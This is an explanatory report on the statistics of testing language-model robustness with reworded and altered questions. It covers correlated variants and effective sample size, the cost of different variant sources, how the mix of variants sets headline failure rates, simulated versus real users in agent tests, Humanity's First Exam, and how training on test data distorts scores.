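A correlation (ρ) of 0.5 is realistic for label-preserving changes. In *Brittlebench*, wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and differences between items accounted for the other half, giving a ρ of roughly 0.5. ρ is higher for models less sensitive to wording. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, with and without a correction for clusters. On MGSM, which has 250 arithmetic questions in ten languages, the correction raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. This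 implies a ρ of about 0.28 and an effective sample size of about 700 rather than 2,500.

The correlation can be much higher when a program generates many questions from one rule. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test on industrial equipment maintenance, has around 45 questions per rule. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.896, so the whole benchmark gave only as much information as 127 to 133 independent questions. A model scoring 75% had a margin of error of ±7.5 points, compared with ±1.2 points if the questions had been independent. Three leading models scored within a point of one another, so the test could not rank them.

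For label-changing edits, ρ may be far lower. A model that ignores an edit and repeats its answer will be right on one version and wrong on the other, which makes the correlation negative. A seed and its variant then estimate average accuracy better than two unrelated questions would. A ρ measured on paraphrases is therefore not a safe estimate of ρ for a contrast set.

The effective number is an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the formula to prompts built from templates and paraphrases, and warns against using the effective number as a real sample size in standard formulas for counts of successes. Calculating the standard error directly from the clusters avoids this problem.

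### Why correlation helps to measure a drop

For measuring how far accuracy falls between seeds and variants, correlation is an advantage. The seed and the variant share the difficulty of the underlying question, and subtracting one result from the other removes it. If results on seeds and variants have the same variance σ², and each of C seeds has one variant, then

standard error of the drop = √(2σ²(1 − ρ) / C)

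Suppose a test uses 1,000 seeds and the model's accuracy is about 80%, so that σ² is 0.16. If the variants came from 1,000 unrelated questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 1.8 percentage points, and a three-point drop could easily be chance. With paired variants and ρ = 0.5, the standard error is 1.3 points, and the same drop would be fairly clear evidence. With ρ = 0.9, the standard error is under 0.6 points.

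Comparing two models on the same questions works the same way. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra questions. In one example, he says that a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores reduces the variance by one third, but his own formula gives one half. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this pairing, combined with averaging several answers to each question, can detect differences several times smaller. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 2,400 answers, 20 to each prompt, were equivalent to only 407 independent answers for comparing different groups of prompts, but the clustering improved precision for comparing models on the same prompts.

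Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses both ideas to test whether further training has changed a model's behaviour. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question and compared the model's answers before and after the training. Because the paraphrases are correlated, he treated each set of six as one unit in the statistics.

Pairing also affects how a tester should spend money. Khashabi and colleagues' formula includes the cost of seeds, but a robustness test often starts from an existing benchmark, where the seeds are free. If the tester can afford 1,500 variants and ρ is 0.5, one variant for each of 1,500 seeds gives a standard error of about 1.0 point for the drop, while three variants for each of 500 seeds give about 1.5 points. Spreading the variants over many seeds is therefore better, unless the tester wants to measure consistency,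 which requires several variants of each seed.

### When each source is cheapest

Programs and language models are the cheapest way to make label-preserving changes at scale. GPT-6.1 Sol could write 10,000 paraphrases without reasoning for about $28. Having three people each check a sample of 200 at $0.05 per check would add $30, for a total of about $0.006 per paraphrase. This price holds only if the sample shows nearly all the paraphrases are valid. If a type of change has a high error rate, as synonyms did in Chataigner and colleagues' study, every item needs to be checked.

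For label-changing edits, the cheapest source depends on how often a model's drafts are correct and how much each check costs. Suppose half of the drafts have wrong answers and the tester requires four matching votes out of five, which leaves about 43% of the drafts. If generating a draft costs $0.02, a usable variant costs about $0.64 with $0.05 checks and $1.80 with $0.15 checks. Crowd workers' inference edits cost between those amounts, at $0.88 to $1.21. If nine out of ten drafts are correct, three votes are enough, and a usable variant costs about $0.20 with the cheaper checks and $0.55 with the more expensive ones. Current models may well be that accurate on simple tasks, in which case machine drafts would be cheaper than human edits.

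Specialist material is expensive because both writing and checking it take an expert's time. If a mathematician paid $90 an hour spends 30 minutes altering a problem and a colleague on the same rate spends 20 minutes solving it, the variant costs $75. A template that produces 50 versions for the same money brings the cost down to $1.50 each. But if the correlation ρ between a model's scores on versions of the same problem is 0.9, the 50 versions provide only as much information about its general ability as 1.1 independent problems. Templates are therefore good value for measuring a model's consistency on a problem, but estimating its general ability requires more problems.

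Using existing material saves the cost of writing, but collecting it still costs money. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) paid native speakers $0.50 to $0.70 for each question and answer they gathered from existing exams, plus $0.05 if they had to extract the text by hand. Beyond 2,000 pairs, the rate fell to $50 per thousand. These prices are for seed questions, not variants of them. An automatic search of Wikipedia's edit history finds variants for little more than the cost of computing, but someone still has to check that the old answers are correct.

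If models may have trained on a test, its owner has to renew it and pay for the writing again. A thousand new crowd edits would cost about $900 to $1,200 each time, and a thousand three-minute edits by specialists paid $90 an hour would cost $4,500. A template can produce new numbers for almost nothing, and Wikipedia's editors keep making new revisions. However, a model that has learned the method for solving a seed can still use it when the numbers change, so testing whether it can solve unfamiliar problems requires new seeds rather than edits of old ones.

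## Which variants predict how a model behaves in use

A valid, inexpensive variant can still be wrong for a tester's purpose. Testers may want to show that a failure exists, estimate how often failures happen in use, or find out how bad the worst case is. Each purpose requires a different way of choosing variants.

One valid variant is enough to show that a failure exists, whether a person or a program wrote it. Contrast sets, CheckList templates and attack algorithms are good at finding failures because they let the tester aim at a suspected weakness. Even a rare failure may be worth fixing, because a model that fails on one message in 10,000 will fail about 100 times a day if it answers a million messages a day.

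To estimate how often failures happen, a tester needs either a sample of what users write or, for each kind of change, its failure rate and how often users make it. Mined variants come closest to such a sample. Wu and colleagues' unselected Wikipedia edits, for example, did little harm to performance on SQuAD, but people edit an encyclopedia differently from how they write to a chatbot. Contrast sets and attacks don't provide this estimate because their makers choose edits that might expose failures.

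To measure worst-case performance, the tester searches for any permitted change to each seed that makes the model fail. The best sources of such changes are attack algorithms and people deliberately trying to make the model fail. The result is only a lower limit on the worst-case failure rate, since a better search may find more failures, and it depends on which changes the tester permits. It is the right measure for a spam filter because spammers, unlike most users, keep trying until a message gets through.

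### How the mix of variants sets the headline figure

Suppose a model fails on 2% of variants with typos, 6% of paraphrases and 20% of variants with an altered fact, which changes the correct answer. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 28% / 3, or 9.3%. But if 70% of the changes users make are typos, 25% are paraphrases and 5% are altered facts, the expected rate is

0.70 × 2% + 0.25 × 6% + 0.05 × 20% = 3.9%

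Both calculations use the same model and the same variants, yet one headline figure is more than twice the other. A tester who reports the 9.3% from an equal mix as a rate in use assumes that users alter facts as often as they mistype.

The mix can also change which model looks better. A second model that fails on 4% of typos, 5% of paraphrases and 13% of altered facts has a failure rate of 7.3% with the equal mix, which is lower than the first model's. With the users' mix, its rate is 4.7%, which is higher than the first model's.

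Testers seldom know the weights well. If altered facts made up 10% of the changes instead of 5%, and typos 65%, the first model's failure rate would rise from 3.9% to 4.8%. A tester who cannot defend one set of weights can publish the failure rate for each type of change and let readers apply their own weights. Some readers will also want to weight failures by harm. Altered facts are only 5% of the changes in the example but cause about a quarter of the failures, and answering from an outdated fact may be worse than failing because of a typo.

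Weighting each kind of variant well does not help if the variants themselves are unlike what users write. Chataigner and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek the same rules for rewriting text in African American English. GPT-4o's edits amounted to 5.4% of the text on average, and DeepSeek's to 21.9%. A failure rate for that dialect could therefore depend heavily on which model wrote the paraphrases.

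### Typing errors and missing words in health questions

People who are ill, tired or in a hurry make mistakes when they ask about their health. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026, *JMIR AI*) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, a smaller model trained on medical text. All three models judged the sentiment of a sentence and sorted medical abstracts by condition, but only the GPT and Llama models answered questions about a medical note.

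A program altered the text by adding typing errors, replacing words with homophones (words that sound alike, such as "heal" and "heel"), or deleting words, each at three strengths. Performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 cases (56%), including 38 in which scores rose. "Stable" means that a score fell by less than 5% of its original value. Scores fell moderately in 104 cases and by more than half in 15.

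These results suggest that the models could cope with a lot of damage to their input, but the 56% does not measure a rate in actual use. Each case is one score for one combination of model, task, kind of change and strength of change. Classification tasks have four scores per combination (accuracy, precision, recall and F1), all calculated from the same answers, so the 270 cases come from only 72 combinations.

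The results behind the average also differed widely by task and model. The share of stable or improved cases was 40% for sentiment, 66% for abstracts and 69% for questions. The GPT model accounted for 34 of the 38 improvements and 12 of the 15 worst falls.

Much of the altered text had far more errors than ordinary writing. Typing errors affected 10% of the characters at the mildest strength, or ten in a 100-character question, and 50% at the strongest. The study cites an estimate that only about 14% of health searches contain any typo. The total counts all three strengths equally, so two-thirds of the cases come from the medium and high settings. Weighting the cases by how often they occur in real use would probably show less harm from typing errors.

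Redaction hurt performance the most, but some of the failures may not reflect a weakness in the models. In one example, redaction removes the word "icterus" from a question about a patient's "scleral icterus", a yellowing of the eyes. A doctor might guess the missing word, but deleting half the words of a sentence will often remove information a reader needs. The study had no human participants, so it did not measure how many of the altered texts people could still understand.

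### Real people and simulated users

A tester could avoid guessing at the mix of variants by recruiting people to use the model. This is slow and expensive, so many tests of agents use a second language model to simulate the user. An agent is a language model that carries out a task, such as changing an order, by talking to a customer and operating software. Like a paraphrasing program, the simulated user generates variants automatically, but each message depends on the agent's last reply, so the tester cannot prepare a fixed list.

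*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that few studies had directly compared simulated users with real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) has since compared 31 simulators with 451 people. Both groups worked with the same agent on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

The simulators behaved more alike than the people did, and they were more cooperative. They gave more information at the start, asked for clarification differently, and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. These differences could raise or lower the agent's success rate. A customer who gives the order number and the reason for a return in the first message makes the agent's job easier, but one who never objects may let a mistake stand. The language models in the study also tended to rate the agent more favourably than people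 did.

Different simulators also produce different results. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) kept GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in about 67% to 71% of tasks when the customer was GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Kimi K2 Thinking. Replacing Sonnet 3.7 with the later Sonnet 4.5 changed the success rate by nearly nine percentage points.

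The same study compared simulated users with people in the United States and found an expected calibration error of 15.1 points. This measure averages the size of the gaps between success rates with simulated users and success rates with people. It can be large even if the overall rates match, because making some tasks too easy does not cancel out making others too hard.

According to both studies, success with a simulator is weak evidence of success with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* still recommends simulators for quick, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons of models. That seems reasonable for agents whose performance differs widely, but a nine-point shift from changing the simulator could easily hide the difference between two agents that perform similarly.

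A cheaper compromise is to have people act as users on a random subset of the tasks and use the gap between their results and the simulated users' results as a correction. If an agent succeeds on 70% of all tasks with simulated users, and on 72% of the subset with simulated users but 60% with people, the gap is 12 points. Subtracting it from 70% gives a fair estimate of 58% for people on the whole test. The correction applies only to that agent and that simulator.

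### Whether the problem fades as models improve

The mix of variants would matter less if strong models hardly reacted to changes in their input. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become robust on each task as they master it, and that researchers may therefore need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

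One study tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. Each item had 24 versions with the same meaning, which differed in wording, the worked examples in the prompt, added random characters, and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. An item counted as robust if the model gave the same answer to all 24 versions, whether or not the answer was right.

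Across all pairs of model and dataset, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency. On film reviews, where every model scored between 95% and 97%, consistency was 81% to 94%. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare this with a model that is right 96% of the time, independently on each version, which would be right on all 24 only 38% of the time (0.96²⁴).

That baseline is easy to beat, because a model's errors will cluster on the ambiguous reviews even if wording affects it a good deal. The consistency figures also look less reassuring to a user. On a task the models had supposedly mastered, 6% to 19% of the reviews received more than one answer, depending on the model. Some of those changes must come from the temperature setting rather than the wording.

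Accuracy is also a poor guide to which of two similar models is more robust. On BoolQ, the open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. The high overall correlation between accuracy and robustness comes from comparing easy tasks with hard ones, rather than comparing similar models.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also found that the kind of change made little difference, as if every change just added noise. If this were true in general, the weights in the earlier example would hardly matter. *Brittlebench* suggests otherwise, because the most harmful change differed from model to model and the ranking often shifted with the kind of edit. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used only light changes that keep the meaning, so their result may apply to typos and paraphrases, but it does not cover altered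 facts or attacks, which they leave to future work.

### Sixteen right answers in a row

The strongest commercial models still make mistakes on easy questions. The five best averaged only 85.8% on Humanity's First Exam, in which Kelly and colleagues gave a model credit for a family of four prompts only if it got every prompt right on four tries each. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.8% on single tries and got all 16 answers right for 92.4% of families, compared with 73.7% of families for Claude Fable 5.2.

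The stricter score combines two problems, failing when the prompt changes and giving different answers to the same prompt. For example, two imaginary models might both always be right on 90% of families. In each of the remaining families, the first model always fails one particular prompt of the four and always gets the other three right. The second has a 25% chance of failing each of the four prompts.

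| Score | Fails one prompt | Fails at random |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one try | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| One prompt, right on four tries | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Four prompts, right on one try each | 90.0% | 93.2% |
| Four prompts, right on four tries each | 90.0% | 90.1% |

The two models have almost identical results in the first and last rows, so a single-try score and a combined score cannot be used to distinguish them. The second row shows the effect of repetition alone, and the third adds the change of prompt, with each prompt used only once. For the second model, asking the same question four times lowers the score as much as asking four different questions.

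GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of single answers wrong and failed 7.6% of families. If its errors had fallen at random across all the prompts, it would have failed about 30% of families (1 − 0.978¹⁶), so the errors must be concentrated in a few. Roughly 29% of its answers in the failed families were wrong. The figures don't show whether, in those families, it failed about one prompt in four every time or all four prompts occasionally.

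A failure that depends on the prompt may not be caused by its wording. According to Faisal, the three variants of each seed change the wording, the objects or the layout while keeping the same logic. Objects may be harder to count in a new picture where more of them overlap. Images appear in 79 of the exam's 136 families, and errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The combined score is therefore a weak guide to how models handle typos and paraphrases.

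Kelly and colleagues wrote the seeds, and Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each one correctly. That check did not cover the variants, whose answer keys matter just as much because one wrong key is enough to make a model fail a whole family.

The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the seeds, lower than the leading models' scores on the full exam. If errors were independent, people with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real people's errors would cluster too, so their score would be higher. But without a human score under the same rule, the 85.8% does not show that models are less reliable than people.

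The exam is good evidence that failures exist, but weaker evidence of how often users will meet them. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with a single-try accuracy of 96% to 98% can fail most multi-step tasks if its errors compound. At 97% per step, a model that cannot correct its mistakes would fail just over half of 23-step tasks. But the exam's prompts are not a sample of such steps, because the researchers began with failures that people had shared on social media, selected seeds that earlier models had failed, and required each failure to seem absurd.

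### When models have trained on the test

All these scores are harder to interpret if the test was in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the questions in a benchmark without having memorised the answers, and has also memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions, both easy and hard. It will score 20% + 80% × 70%, or 76%, on the seeds. Its score on variants depends on whether it still recognises the reworded questions and, if so, whether it repeats the memorised answers.

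| Items | Recognises changed questions | Recognises only the exact wording |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 76% | 76% |
| Label-preserving variants | 76% | 70% |
| Label-changing variants | 56% | 70% |
| New questions | 70% | 70% |

Both scores in the middle column are six points too high, although the model looks perfectly robust to rewording. The label-changing variants expose the memorised answers but make the model look worse than it is. In the last column, the model handles new wording as well as it handles new questions, but the six-point drop makes it look fragile.

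Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that memorisation had little effect on their results, because a memorised original would often score high while its paraphrases did not, and they saw few such cases. This is evidence against the last column but not the middle one. The film reviews and BoolQ, on which their models were most consistent, have been public for years, so some of that consistency could come from answers the models had already seen.

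Publication weakens each source of variants in a different way:

- Hand-written contrast sets are small and fixed. Once a model has trained on the variants and their answers, even label-changing edits no longer catch it.
- Rules can produce new typos at any time, but the question underneath stays the same, so a memorised answer still works. Developers can also train a model on the rule itself. A high score then shows that the model can handle that program's typos, which may differ from the ones people make.
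- Attack algorithms search afresh for each model, so there is no fixed list to memorise. A developer can still train against one algorithm and leave the model open to another.
- Templates with new numbers defeat memorised answers but not memorised methods.
- New Wikipedia revisions give a model a passage it has not seen, while the question and usually the answer remain old.

New variants of an old seed therefore solve only part of the problem. For Humanity's First Exam, Google wrote new seeds and kept 432 of the 544 prompts private. According to Rojas, the evaluations also run without internet access, so a model cannot look up the answers. A contest open until December 15, 2026 invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models get wrong. These questions will keep the exam difficult, but choosing them because today's models fail them puts those models at a disadvantage in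 any comparison with later ones.

Comparing scores on the public and private parts could reveal whether a model has trained on the public prompts, but the public part is rather small for this. If the split keeps families together, 112 prompts make 28 families. A model that passes 85.8% of the private families should pass about 24 of the 28 public ones, but it would pass at least 27 by luck about 8% of the time. Only a perfect public score would be fairly strong evidence that the model had seen the public prompts.
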